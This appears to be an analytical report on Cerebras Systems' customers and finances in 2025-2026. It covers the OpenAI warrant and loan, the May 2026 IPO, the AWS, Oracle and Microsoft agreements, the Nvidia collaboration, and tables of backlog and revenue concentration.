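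The case for the arrangement is that Cerebras had to spend heavily before it could collect from OpenAI. It had an operating loss of $145.9 million in 2025 and needed to build machines and rent data centers on a scale it had never attempted. OpenAI's loan paid for some of that work before Cerebras could sell shares to the public.

The warrant also gives OpenAI a reason to want Cerebras to succeed, since OpenAI would benefit from a rising share price along with Cerebras's other investors. About 70% of the shares depend on capacity milestones, so OpenAI gets most of them only if the relationship continues.

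The opposing view is that Cerebras won the contract partly by giving OpenAI a discount in shares. OpenAI pays almost nothing for the shares, so if their price fell, it would lose potential gains but little of its own money. It can also sell vested shares while it remains a customer, subject to any trading restrictions.

OpenAI has the same conflict over price that G42 had, though a milder one. Even with a 13% stake, OpenAI would lose only about 13 cents as a shareholder for each dollar cut from its bill, compared with one cent for G42.

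The loan did more for Cerebras than the warrant, because it provided money when Cerebras needed to build. The warrant is mostly a volume discount, and its cost rises with the share price. Neither made Cerebras less dependent on OpenAI. After the listing, Cerebras had enough money to build without a customer's loan, but it still needed OpenAI's orders to fill the new capacity.

### Limits on selling to OpenAI's competitors

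Cerebras disclosed that some of its customer contracts, including OpenAI's, also stop it from supporting, working with or selling certain products and services to specified competitors of those customers. It did not name the competitors when it described this risk, or say which products the restriction covers.

Cerebras acknowledged that such terms could keep it from winning business from major technology companies and limit its ability to diversify. Few companies can place orders on OpenAI's scale, and several of them develop competing AI models. If the restriction covers two or three of these companies, Cerebras would lose some of the customers best able to reduce OpenAI's share of its revenue.

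The restriction still allows Cerebras to run some models made by OpenAI's competitors. By June it had begun business trials of Gemma 4, a Google DeepMind model whose weights are free to download. It also offered Kimi K2.6, another open model, to business customers. The contract may treat running a competitor's published model for an ordinary business differently from selling capacity to the competitor.

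As a prospective shareholder, OpenAI would profit if Cerebras sold to as many companies as possible, but it also develops AI and benefits when its rivals can't buy the same fast computing. OpenAI asked for exclusivity, or at least accepted it, which suggests that it cared more about its advantage over rivals than about extra sales for Cerebras.

### The May 2026 listing

On April 17, 2026, Cerebras filed publicly for its second attempt at a listing. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026) estimated that it would raise up to $2.0 billion. Futurum's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (2026) put its target valuation at about $23 billion.

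Demand proved much stronger. Cerebras first proposed a price of $115 to $125 a share but sold at $185, 48% above the top of that range. Cerebras (2026) announced that trading would begin on Nasdaq on May 14 under the symbol CBRS. The underwriting banks bought all the extra shares they had an option on, bringing the total sold to 34.5 million. Cerebras raised $6.4 billion before costs, more than three times Renaissance Capital's estimate, and called the sale the largest stock market listing by a semiconductor company.

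Cerebras made a profit of $237.8 million in 2025, of which $87.9 million belonged to common shareholders. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) reported the smaller figure as net income. Futurum attributed the whole $237.8 million to a non-cash change in a liability connected with G42.

### How Cerebras presented its customers to investors

In the letter that opens the prospectus, Cerebras's founders named OpenAI and AWS under the heading "Selected by the Leaders" but did not mention G42 or MBZUAI. The OpenAI and AWS agreements described in the letter produced no revenue in 2025, when the two Abu Dhabi buyers, G42 and MBZUAI, supplied 86% of Cerebras's revenue.

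Cerebras did disclose the Abu Dhabi buyers' shares of revenue in its risk warnings and in its discussion of the business, where it presented the two as "Sovereign AI" customers. But an investor who read only the founders' letter would have learned more about where Cerebras hoped its revenue would come from than about its actual sources up to then.

Cerebras also told investors that its ten largest customers of 2025 had increased their combined spending by about 80% within 12 months of their first purchases. This is weak evidence of broad demand, because the group includes G42 and MBZUAI, which are so much larger than the others that they could account for most of the increase.

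Cerebras expected the OpenAI agreement to provide a substantial part of its revenue for several years. It warned that OpenAI might later need less computing, buy more from competitors or become unable to meet its commitments, and that OpenAI could cancel some or all of the agreement if deliveries or service fell short. Even the expectation of trouble with OpenAI could lower Cerebras's share price, the company said.

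New shareholders also faced dilution, a fall in their percentage ownership as others receive shares. The planned sale of 30 million shares would give them 13.9% of the company, but Cerebras calculated that this would fall to 9.9% if holders of existing options, warrants and other share rights used them all. OpenAI's warrant covered more shares than any other item in that calculation.

### How analysts judged the new customer base

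*Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI* (Hornstein, Roof and Weinberg) places OpenAI among the winners from the listing, alongside two venture capital firms that had backed Cerebras. Those firms had paid for their shares, while OpenAI had obtained its rights to shares through a loan and a promise to buy computing.

Four days after the public filing, the semiconductor research firm TechInsights published *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026), which welcomed the growth in revenue and the agreements with OpenAI and AWS. But the firm judged that customer concentration and geopolitics remained "unaddressed" and posed significant risks.

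That verdict is a little harsh on geopolitics, because a change in US policy toward the Emirates would threaten a much smaller share of Cerebras's revenue once OpenAI's capacity comes into service. TechInsights has a stronger case on concentration. OpenAI would pay at least $5 billion a year with all 750 megawatts running, on the estimate above. Cerebras's other customers would together have to spend as much to keep OpenAI's share of revenue to half, and that is roughly ten times Cerebras's total revenue in 2025.

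## Early to mid-2026: Amazon Web Services becomes a customer

AWS is one of the few companies that could order computing on the scale that OpenAI did. It announced a partnership with Cerebras in March 2026 and signed the full commercial agreement in June. But by August the agreement had added nothing to Cerebras's backlog, and the launch on Bedrock had slipped to 2027.

### From term sheet to contract

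Amazon and Cerebras announced the partnership on March 13, 2026. Amazon (2026) expected to launch the service on Bedrock "in the next couple of months" and to add open-source language models and its own Nova models later in the year. Cerebras (2026) said AWS was installing CS-3 systems, the computers that house Cerebras's wafer-scale chips, in AWS data centers. Neither company gave the number of machines. IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers* called the partnership multiyear and noted that the companies had kept its financial details private.

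At that stage AWS had signed only a binding term sheet, which sets out the main terms of a deal before the parties agree on a full contract. Cerebras disclosed in its prospectus that this was still the case when it went public in May, although its founders wrote in their opening letter that the partnership had started in March.

The companies signed the definitive agreement in June, and Cerebras issued Amazon's warrant in connection with it on June 19. Four days later, Feldman told analysts that the agreement would start the technical collaboration and preparations for installation in AWS's data centers, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). When one analyst asked whether the deal would come to tens of megawatts, hundreds, or as much as a gigawatt, Feldman declined to answer.

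In August Cerebras gave a new date for Bedrock. It expected the service to be generally available, which normally means open to all customers, by the first quarter of 2027, according to the call transcript from Stock Alarm (2026). Zhitong Finance puts the launch in the first quarter of 2026, which must be an error because that quarter had ended more than four months before the call.

The new date was roughly eight to ten months later than the March announcement implied. The negotiations probably caused part of the delay, since the companies signed the contract about a month after the original launch target.

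### How two kinds of machine share the work

Inference has two phases. In "prefill" the model processes the prompt, and in "decode" it writes the answer. Most operators run both on the same chip. AWS and Cerebras plan to run them on different machines, an arrangement that engineers call disaggregated inference. It works in four steps:

1. A Bedrock customer sends a prompt, and servers with Amazon's own AI chip, Trainium3, process all of it.
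2. The servers save the results in a key-value cache, a store of numbers for every token in the prompt. The model needs these numbers again each time it writes a new token.
3. The servers send the cache to a CS-3 over Elastic Fabric Adapter, Amazon's high-speed network.
4. The CS-3 writes the answer one token at a time and adds each new token's numbers to the cache.

Prefill and decode need different hardware because the model has the whole prompt from the start but has to produce the answer one token at a time. During prefill, a chip can work on thousands of tokens at once. It reads each of the model's stored numbers once and uses it for many tokens, so calculation speed is the limit. During decode, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to reread the whole model for each token and is limited by how fast it can read memory.

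The wafer can read 21 petabytes a second from its memory, which Cerebras says is 2,625 times the rate of Nvidia's B200. The B200 therefore reads about 8 terabytes a second, so it could read the 70-billion-number model from the earlier example, which takes up 140 gigabytes, about 57 times a second. Without further optimizations, a single B200 could write at most about 57 tokens a second for one user. Operators can go faster by spreading a model over several GPUs. Cerebras says its own systems write thousands of tokens a second, compared with hundreds on GPUs.

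Trainium suits prefill better because its strength is dense calculation. AWS also has plenty of other uses for it. For example, Amazon says OpenAI has agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, as much as OpenAI would buy from Cerebras if it exercised its full option.

### What the fivefold gain is measured against

Cerebras claims that the split will increase throughput up to five times. Throughput is the number of tokens a system produces each second for all its users combined, while speed is the number each user receives. According to Stock Alarm, Feldman told analysts in August that GPUs can reach high throughput only at low speeds, whereas Cerebras machines are very fast but have only moderate throughput.

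The fivefold gain is relative to Cerebras machines that handle both phases themselves. A user would not get an answer five times sooner, and the figure does not measure the gain over GPUs. In March Cerebras described the benefit as five times more high-speed capacity "in the same hardware footprint". By August Feldman described it as up to five times as many tokens from each Cerebras system.

The August version leaves out the Trainium servers, which also cost money and use power. If each CS-3 produces five times as many tokens but needs Trainium servers beside it, the gain for the whole installation is less than fivefold. The March version would be a stronger claim if the "footprint" included those servers, but Cerebras didn't define the term.

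Amazon says that decode typically takes up most of the time in inference. If prefill takes less than half of a machine's time, moving it elsewhere can't double the machine's output, which seems at first to rule out such a large gain.

A fast decoder changes the proportions, though. Suppose a GPU spends one second on prefill and nine on decode. A machine with the same prefill speed that decodes 15 times faster would spend 0.6 seconds on decode, so prefill would take up more than 60% of its time. Moving prefill to other hardware would raise the machine's output to about 2.7 times the original. A fivefold increase would require prefill to take up 80% of the machine's time, which is more likely with long prompts, such as when a coding assistant processes a large body of existing code. This calculation ignores other possible gains, such as freeing memory to serve more users at once.

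The split also works well only when the traffic has the expected mix of long and short prompts. Some Trainium servers sit idle if prompts are shorter than the operator planned for, and the CS-3s have to wait if prompts are longer. According to MarketBeat, Cerebras executives told analysts in June that the design was worth most to hyperscalers like AWS, because they can send suitable requests to the split system and the rest elsewhere. AWS and Cerebras plan to support both arrangements, and Cerebras expects most customers to want access to both.

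With a fivefold gain in throughput, AWS would need only a fifth as many CS-3s to produce a given number of tokens, so Cerebras would sell more machines only if cheaper fast tokens attracted enough extra use. Feldman expects the lower cost to bring in more price-sensitive customers. But in June the executives said nobody had yet deployed a true system of this kind, and they couldn't estimate how much of its value would come from the Cerebras part.

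Cerebras has also built a similar system with the chipmaker AMD, whose Helios computers handle prefill. Cerebras expected that system to enter production in the fourth quarter of 2026, before the Bedrock launch, so the company does not depend on AWS to show that the approach works.

### Who buys the machines and who runs them

Feldman told analysts in June that all the Cerebras machines for this service go into AWS's own data centers. OpenAI can choose between Cerebras's data centers and OpenAI's own.

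This is an advantage for Cerebras. Feldman said data centers limited its growth more than demand or chip supply did. Cerebras should be able to supply machines to AWS without finding buildings and power or signing more long leases.

AWS will sell the service through Bedrock and run it on Nitro, the system that provides security and isolation for its other servers. Its customers can therefore use Cerebras chips under their existing AWS contracts and near the data they already store there. Cerebras manages machines for some customers that own them, but neither company has said who will maintain the ones at AWS.

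The companies also haven't disclosed whether AWS will buy the machines, rent them or pay by usage. The warrant terms refer only to Amazon's payments to Cerebras under the agreement, which could take any of these forms.

Whether AWS buys the machines or pays by use affects when Cerebras records revenue and who bears the risk of weak demand. Suppose AWS installs machines worth $200 million and its customers use only half the capacity. If AWS had bought the machines, Cerebras would have recorded the $200 million, and the weak demand would hurt it later through a smaller next order. If AWS paid by use, Cerebras would receive less from the start and might still own machines that sat half idle.

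OpenAI's restriction on sales to its competitors evidently allows this agreement, even though Amazon develops the Nova models and plans to run them on Cerebras hardware. Either the contract does not name Amazon as a competitor, or the restriction does not cover this kind of service.

### Minimum commitments and revenue from use

Neither company has disclosed a minimum that AWS must buy, and Cerebras's backlog suggests that any minimum was small. According to Stock Alarm, Feldman told investors in August that the $25 billion backlog included no business from AWS or any other hyperscaler. That figure was for the end of June, after the companies had signed the definitive agreement.

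A firm order lasting several years would normally appear in backlog. The most likely explanation is that the agreement set the terms on which AWS could buy and left the size of most orders for later. AWS may still have committed to a small first purchase, since accounting rules let companies leave contracts expected to last a year or less out of backlog. OpenAI, by contrast, has to buy 750 megawatts.

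Cerebras's revenue from AWS above any guaranteed minimum depends on AWS's customers choosing models that run on Cerebras hardware and buying enough tokens to justify more machines. AWS can promote the service to its many business customers, but it also has its own chips to sell. If customers prefer slower, cheaper models, AWS can stop ordering, and Cerebras would have little contractual protection unless the companies have agreed to an undisclosed minimum.

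Demand from programmers is the best reason to expect more than a small order from Amazon. Cerebras estimates that AI agents writing code generate about 15 times as many tokens per query as ordinary chat, so a faster model can save developers noticeable time, and some customers will probably pay extra for it.

The date of the first revenue from AWS is also unclear. Feldman said in June that investors should expect AWS to have an effect in 2027. In August he spoke of "first revenue starting in mid-2027", but he had just mentioned talks with other hyperscalers, so he may not have meant AWS. If AWS buys the machines outright, Cerebras should be able to record some revenue by the time Bedrock customers start using them. A start in mid-2027 would fit better with AWS paying according to use.

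### Amazon's warrant

With the June agreement, Cerebras gave an Amazon investment company a warrant to buy up to 2,696,678 shares at $100 each. Amazon could buy 269,668 of them, or 10%, immediately. The other 2,427,010 vest in batches as Amazon's total payments to Cerebras pass set thresholds by June 2031. Amazon has until June 19, 2033 to exercise the warrant, according to Cerebras's first-quarter report.

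If all the shares vested, Amazon would pay $269.7 million for about 1.2% of Cerebras, based on shares outstanding in mid-June. The shares carry no votes, and Amazon would have far more influence over the company as a customer than as an owner.

If Cerebras were taken over before Amazon had earned 1,618,007 shares, or 60% of the warrant, Amazon's vested total would rise to that number. Amazon could therefore receive a large part of the shares without the spending they would otherwise require. At a takeover price of $185 a share, for example, it would gain about $138 million.

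The $100 price makes Amazon's warrant much less generous than OpenAI's, which lets OpenAI buy shares for almost nothing. The table compares the two warrants at the May listing price of $185 and the November 12, 2026 closing price of $97.75, assuming every share has vested.

| | Amazon | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Shares covered | 2,696,678 | 33,445,026 |
| Price per share | $100 | $0.00001 |
| Cost of buying them all | $269.7 million | about $334 |
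| Gain at $185 a share | $229 million | $6,187 million |
| Gain at $97.75 a share | none | $3,269 million |

On November 12, buying a share under the warrant would have cost Amazon $2.25 more than buying one on the stock market. The fall in Cerebras's share price had wiped out all of Amazon's potential gain since the listing and about half of OpenAI's. Amazon's warrant still had some value, because the share price could rise again before 2033.

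Amazon's position had looked much better in June. MarketBeat shows a closing price of $227.34 alongside its transcript of the June call. At that price, Amazon would have gained about $34 million on the shares that vested immediately, before it had sold any Cerebras service on Bedrock.

Cerebras had not yet put an accounting value on the warrant when it filed its first-quarter report, but its June balance sheet allows an estimate. Its customer warrant assets rose from $516.1 million at the end of March to $1,128.4 million at the end of June, even after it deducted $44.3 million of them from revenue, so it must have added about $656.6 million during the quarter. G42's April warrant accounts for $149.4 million of this, which leaves an estimate of about $507.2 million.

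If that remainder relates only to Amazon, Cerebras valued the whole warrant at about $188 a share. But some of it may relate to OpenAI, whose shares tied to Cerebras's $40 billion market value may have vested in the same quarter. Subtracting the $457.2 million for those shares leaves $50.0 million, or about $185 for each share that Amazon could buy immediately. By either calculation, the full warrant was worth roughly $500 million.

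Cerebras will deduct the value of Amazon's vested shares from GAAP revenue, as it does with its other customer warrants. The deduction is based on their value in June, so the later fall in the share price will not reduce it.

### What the warrant suggests about Amazon's spending

Cerebras tied 90% of the shares to payments to reward Amazon for buying more. Having several thresholds suggests that the companies thought Amazon's spending could vary. But Cerebras has not published the dollar amounts of the thresholds, and the terms it has disclosed don't oblige Amazon to reach any of them. If Amazon spends too little, it doesn't earn the remaining shares.

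OpenAI's contract offers a rough way to judge the scale. If OpenAI never uses its option for more capacity, it should receive shares worth nearly 8% of its $20 billion commitment, valued as of the date Cerebras granted the warrant. If Amazon's $500 million warrant represented the same discount, the top threshold would be about $6.5 billion, or $1.3 billion a year over five years. Cerebras may have offered Amazon a bigger discount to win its first hyperscaler. At 20%, the threshold would be $2.5 billion, or $500 million a year.

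These totals are guesses about what Amazon might spend to earn every share, and the real thresholds could be well outside this range. Even the larger total would bring in about a quarter of the $5 billion or more that OpenAI should pay each year once all its committed capacity is running. Amazon could therefore earn its whole warrant and still be a much smaller customer than OpenAI.

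## October and November 2026: Oracle and Microsoft sign

Cerebras announced its second hyperscaler customer, Oracle, on October 27, 2026, four months after it signed with AWS. Microsoft followed on November 12. Either company could afford to buy enough to change Cerebras's customer base, but nobody has disclosed how much either agreed to buy.

### What Oracle announced

Oracle made the announcement at AI World, its annual conference. It plans to offer Cerebras Inference on OCI to customers of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI) in calendar year 2027, according to Sugue's *Cerebras to bring fast AI inference to Oracle cloud* (2026). The companies expect AI labs, businesses and developers to use it, mainly for agents, which are AI programs that work through a task in many steps. An agent that makes 30 model calls in a row takes ten minutes if each call takes 20 seconds, but one minute if each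 call takes two seconds.

Mahesh Thiagarajan, the president of OCI, said that Cerebras would add "another ultrafast and deterministic option" to Oracle's range. "Deterministic" usually means that the hardware's timing is predictable. Cerebras is one of several AI hardware suppliers in Oracle's plans. CBINEWS's *打造 Oracle Cloud Infrastructure 的下一个十年* (2026), an article written in Oracle's voice about its cloud's next decade, lists Cerebras with SambaNova and Positron, two other makers of inference hardware. Oracle also offers Nvidia and AMD processors and plans to add Google's AI chips.

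Oracle plans to expand its use of Nvidia's newest systems to several gigawatts, and its use of Google's chips to gigawatt scale over several years. For Cerebras, it gave only the launch year. This suggests that Oracle is starting with a much smaller Cerebras installation, though it may not have decided how much to expand it.

Even a small part of Oracle's budget would matter to Cerebras. Oracle plans to spend $70 billion on capital projects in the year to May 2027, up from $55.7 billion the year before, according to Dina's *Oracle will offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027* (2026). One percent of that would be $700 million, about three-quarters of the core revenue Cerebras expected for 2026. Oracle also added 850 megawatts of data center capacity in one quarter, more than the 750 megawatts OpenAI has committed to buy from Cerebras over several years.

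Oracle also plans to equip its cloud with Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI developed with the chipmaker Broadcom. OpenAI must still pay for the capacity it has ordered from Cerebras, but having its own chip gives it an alternative when it decides whether to extend those orders or use its option on a further 1.25 gigawatts.

### Whether Oracle buys the machines

Oracle will resell Cerebras computing to its customers from machines in Oracle's data centers. It is not public whether Oracle will buy those machines, rent them or pay Cerebras a share of what customers spend. Dina notes that Oracle did not say how much Cerebras hardware it would use.

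A purchase seems the most likely arrangement, but the evidence is thin. The best evidence is a ServerNews report that Cerebras's $86 million of core hardware revenue in the third quarter did not include the Oracle agreement. There would be little reason to mention Oracle beside that figure unless its payments were going to count as hardware revenue. But the quarter ended almost four weeks before the announcement, so the remark may mean only that the deal came too late to count.

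Cerebras would welcome a hardware sale. Its GAAP hardware revenue fell 29% over the year, from $96.8 million to $68.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St. In November, Feldman told analysts that long waits and higher prices for GPUs had created an opening for Cerebras, "particularly on the hardware side". Cerebras is also short of data center space, and a machine in Oracle's building doesn't use any of it.

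Oracle's timing may depend on which machine it wants. Cerebras plans to move from the CS-3 to the CS-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and to start making the CS-5 around the middle of the year. Oracle has promised its service "in 2027" without a more specific date, so it has some reason to wait for the newer hardware. If it does, Cerebras would receive most of the revenue late in 2027 or afterward.

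The plan to serve AI labs may conflict with OpenAI's restriction on sales to its competitors. The restriction might not apply to a competitor that rented Cerebras computing from Oracle, because its contract would be with Oracle. OpenAI would have wanted to close that gap, so Oracle may have had to accept limits on whom it can serve. If it did, Cerebras may be unable to reach some of the labs best able to place large orders, even through Oracle's cloud.

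### What Cerebras disclosed about Microsoft

Cerebras disclosed the Microsoft agreement with its third-quarter results on November 12. The release referred only to a "top three hyperscaler", but Feldman named Microsoft in an interview. EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026) reports that he told CNBC that revenue from the agreement could begin in the first quarter of 2027.

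Feldman gave analysts the same date, but called it the first quarter of "fiscal 2027". He must have meant Cerebras's fiscal year, which runs from January to December according to Stock Analysis' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)*, because the first quarter of Microsoft's fiscal 2027 began in July 2026 and had already ended. He also said the companies had signed about a month earlier, which puts the signing in mid-October.

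Cerebras has not disclosed:

- how much Microsoft will pay, or whether it guaranteed any minimum
- how many machines or megawatts the agreement covers
- how long it lasts
- which AI models the machines will run
- whether Microsoft received a customer warrant, as G42, OpenAI and Amazon did

Feldman promised to give details in 2027, according to ServerNews. Microsoft seems to have left the announcement to Cerebras, whereas Oracle's cloud president publicly endorsed his company's deal. By early December, neither Cerebras nor Microsoft appeared to have said anything more about the terms.

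Cerebras's reliance on OpenAI depends partly on which models Microsoft runs on its machines. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud and also develops its own. If it uses the machines mainly for OpenAI's models, Cerebras will gain a customer, but a fall in demand for those models would hurt its sales to both companies. If Microsoft runs its own models, Cerebras's sales to it would depend less on demand for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's contract with Cerebras would have to allow the sale, as it evidently does for Amazon's Nova models.

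The short gap between signing and revenue suggests that Cerebras may be shipping machines to Microsoft's own data centers, or renting Microsoft a small amount of capacity to begin with. Cerebras expected its cloud revenue to stay roughly flat in the fourth quarter because it lacked data center capacity, and it did not expect to start adding more until December. That left little room for a large new cloud customer by early 2027.

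### Nvidia's agreement with Cerebras

On December 1, NVIDIA (2026) announced a multiyear collaboration with Cerebras that could make Cerebras's chips more useful to both Oracle and Microsoft. It splits inference as the AWS service does, but with Nvidia's GPUs in place of Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia GB300 racks process the prompt, Cerebras CS-3s generate the answer, and Nvidia's Dynamo software coordinates the two.

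Oracle and Microsoft already run large quantities of Nvidia hardware, so they could add Cerebras machines to it without adopting a third company's chip for the first phase. The fit is especially close for Oracle, which already offers Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia and Cerebras plan to pair those systems with the CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027.

The design also reduces the time that first-phase hardware sits idle when prompts are short, which is one weakness of splitting the work. Nvidia says operators can move its GPUs between the first phase and other tasks as demand changes, which should be easy for a cloud company with many kinds of customers.

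The combined system was due in Cerebras's own cloud before the end of 2026. Nvidia said installations in customers' data centers had begun, but did not name those customers in its summary of the deal. The collaboration does not oblige Oracle or Microsoft to buy more Cerebras machines, but it removes a practical reason to buy only a few.

### How the count reaches three

ServerNews, drawing on the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, called Microsoft the third cloud giant to choose Cerebras's hardware, after AWS and Oracle. Cerebras's own phrase, "top three hyperscaler", refers to Microsoft's rank among cloud companies, not the order in which it became a customer.

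Industry rankings usually put AWS, Microsoft and Google at the top. By November, Cerebras had signed AWS and Microsoft from that group, as well as Oracle. Microsoft was the last of the three hyperscalers to be announced but may not have been the last to sign. It signed in mid-October, before Oracle's deal became public, and Oracle's signing date is unknown.

Whether Oracle counts as a hyperscaler depends on the definition. Oracle uses the term for itself in *OCI redefines top-level AI performance with Zettascale10 and Acceleron* (Zeichick, 2025), an article on its website that calls the company "the hyperscaler". The article in CBINEWS also uses the term, describing Oracle's plan to become the first hyperscaler other than Google to offer Google's AI chips.

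Oracle's revenue supports its description of itself as a hyperscaler, though it has an obvious interest in using the term. Its cloud infrastructure business took in $7.4 billion in the first quarter of its fiscal 2027, up 121% from a year earlier. A company of that size that rents computing to others meets any definition based on scale. Only a definition limited to the few largest companies would exclude it, and under that definition Cerebras has two hyperscaler customers, not three.

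Google is missing under either definition. It designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and has begun supplying them to other clouds. Oracle (2026) announced on the day of the Cerebras deal that it would offer them too, so Google competes with Cerebras for space in Oracle's data centers. Google could still become a customer, since Amazon also makes its own AI chips and found a use for Cerebras's machines beside them. But Google needs an outside supplier less than Oracle does.

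### How investors reacted

Cerebras's shares rose about 9.5% on the day of the Oracle announcement. On November 12 they closed at $97.75, then gained almost 18% in late trading after the company published its results and Feldman named Microsoft. That would put the price at about $115, still well below the $185 at which Cerebras listed in May. It would also add nearly $4 billion to the company's market value, based on the mid-June share count.

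International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026) linked the November rise to Microsoft in its headline. 24/7 Wall St. instead wrote that traders "bought the guidance", because Cerebras had raised its revenue forecast for 2026. Its adjusted operating margin of −14% was also better than the −24% it had forecast. Because all this news came at once, it is unclear how much of the gain was due to Microsoft.

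The October rise is better evidence of how much investors think a hyperscaler customer is worth to Cerebras, because the company published no results that day. But investors had to guess the size of the deal, because they couldn't calculate it from the terms.

### Whether the backlog shows that the deals are small

Wheatley looked for the missing information in Cerebras's backlog, which had risen from $25 billion in August to $26 billion at the end of September. He thought such a small increase did little to settle concerns that the agreements with AWS, Oracle and Microsoft were "on the small side".

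ServerNews reports that the September figure of $26.1 billion excluded both Oracle and Microsoft, so the dates are a problem for the reasoning. It is sound in principle, since a firm $5 billion commitment from a hyperscaler would have lifted the total to about $30 billion.

The figure therefore has to be read separately for each company.

| | AWS | Oracle | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the agreement | signed June 2026 | announced October 27, 2026 | signed about mid-October 2026 |
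| In the September 30 backlog? | possibly | no | no |
| Largest firm multi-year order that fits the figure | about $0.9 billion | no limit | no limit |

Cerebras's September backlog of $26.1 billion does not include Microsoft's order, which the companies signed about two weeks after the quarter ended, so it can't be used to estimate the order's size.

The same is probably true of Oracle, though its signing date is unknown. If Oracle signed in October, Cerebras had nothing to include. If it signed in September and Cerebras left the deal out, the most likely reason would be that Oracle had not yet made a firm commitment. That would support Wheatley's suspicion, but it would not be evidence about later orders.

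AWS, by contrast, signed more than three months before the end of September. Feldman said in August that the June backlog contained no hyperscaler business, so any firm AWS order in the September backlog must have been added during the third quarter.

The increase in backlog puts a limit on such an order. Backlog rises when customers sign contracts and falls as Cerebras earns the revenue, so the growth in the total understates the new business. Cerebras's backlog rose by $0.7 billion, from $25.4 billion to $26.1 billion, while the company earned $210.8 million of GAAP revenue. If all of that revenue came out of backlog, the additions were:

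$0.7 billion (increase in backlog) + $0.2 billion (revenue earned) = $0.9 billion

Pay-as-you-go revenue is never counted in backlog, so the actual additions were probably a little lower. Cancellations could have offset other new orders, but ServerNews reports that customers had not yet used their right to cancel late deliveries.

AWS's part of the $0.9 billion was probably small. Cerebras also expanded its agreement with OpenAI during the quarter, and other customers regularly sign contracts. Backlog had already grown by $0.8 billion in the first half of the year without any contribution from a hyperscaler, from the $24.6 billion that Stock Analysis gives for the end of 2025. Even if AWS accounted for all of the $0.9 billion, its firm commitment would be less than 5% of OpenAI's.

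Wheatley's inference therefore holds for AWS, but only for what AWS has promised, not for what it will spend. AWS could become a large customer through usage-based payments and short-term orders without ever adding much to the backlog.

The exclusion removes one argument that the Oracle and Microsoft deals are small, but it doesn't show that they are large. A better reason for caution is that the companies have not disclosed the terms. Cerebras gave the capacity of the OpenAI deal, 750 megawatts, when it announced it. In November its shares were trading at little more than half their listing price, so it had a strong reason to publish any impressive figure for the new deals. The lack of one is only moderate evidence that the deals are small, because Microsoft may have insisted on confidentiality and Oracle rarely needs to tell the market about one supplier among many.

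Cerebras's forecasts also support this. In August, before it announced either deal, Cerebras planned to more than triple its revenue in 2027. In November, it still expected revenue to roughly triple. But a shortage of data centers limits how much it can deliver in 2027, so even a large order might not have changed that forecast.

The December 31 backlog will be the first that can include all three companies. If it rises by several billion dollars, at least one large customer has made a firm commitment, and the notes to the accounts may help identify which. A small rise would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect either a modest order or a large agreement under which the hyperscaler pays only for what its customers use.

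## Who supplied Cerebras's revenue and backlog by September 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, Cerebras got 45% of its revenue from MBZUAI and G42, two related Abu Dhabi buyers, and 34% from OpenAI. A year earlier, the Abu Dhabi buyers had supplied 84% and OpenAI nothing. Revenue had become less concentrated, but these three customers still supplied 79% of it. OpenAI also accounted for most of the backlog, so Cerebras depends more on a single buyer for its future revenue than for its current revenue.

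### Customer shares by quarter

| Quarter | Total revenue | MBZUAI | G42 | OpenAI | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $99.5 million | 24% | 64% | 0% | 12% |
| July to September 2025 | $135.7 million | 70% | 14% | 0% | 16% |
| January to March 2026 | $193.4 million | 63% | 11% | 9% | 17% |
| April to June 2026 | $180.1 million | – | – | 32% | – |
| July to September 2026 | $210.8 million | 38% | 7% | 34% | 21% |

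The dashes for April to June 2026 stand for the 68% of revenue that MBZUAI, G42 and everyone else supplied between them.

Cerebras's first-quarter report calls its two largest customers A and B. Customer A is evidently MBZUAI, because it accounted for 78% of the money customers owed Cerebras at the end of 2025, and a Cerebras filing gives the same figure for the university. The filing is quoted by PolicyRisk, a site that collects companies' risk disclosures. Customer B must then be G42, the buyer related to MBZUAI.

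The same report breaks revenue down by where Cerebras bills the customer, which understates its dependence on Abu Dhabi. In the first quarter of 2025, Cerebras billed $24.6 million in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. MBZUAI's share of revenue was about $23.9 million, which accounts for nearly all of that. G42's share was about $63.7 million, so Cerebras must have billed G42 almost entirely in the United States. An investor who relied on the regional figures would have put Abu Dhabi's share of revenue at 25% or less, when it was 88%.

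Cerebras's accounts for March 2026 show a third large debtor, "Customer C", which owed about $20 million, or 32% of the unpaid bills, but supplied less than 10% of the quarter's revenue. Customer C could be OpenAI, which supplied just under 10%. But Cerebras credited $21.6 million of OpenAI's bills against its loan, which should have kept OpenAI's unpaid balance low. Customer C may instead be a smaller buyer that Cerebras billed in advance.

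### The third quarter in dollars

Multiplying each share by total revenue shows where the growth came from. The amounts are approximate because the shares are whole percentages.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI | $95.0 million | $80.1 million | −$14.9 million |
| G42 | $19.0 million | $14.8 million | −$4.2 million |
| OpenAI | $0 | $71.7 million | +$71.7 million |
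| Everyone else | $21.7 million | $44.3 million | +$22.6 million |
| Total | $135.7 million | $210.8 million | +$75.1 million |

OpenAI's spending nearly equaled the entire increase in Cerebras's revenue. Smaller customers roughly doubled their spending, and that increase slightly exceeded the fall in revenue from Abu Dhabi.

Excluding OpenAI, Cerebras's revenue grew 77% year over year in the first quarter of 2026, 19% in the second and 2% in the third. These figures exaggerate the slowdown because Cerebras deducts part of the value of customer warrants from hardware revenue. With that deduction added back, growth was about 46% in the second quarter and 15% in the third, still well below the first.

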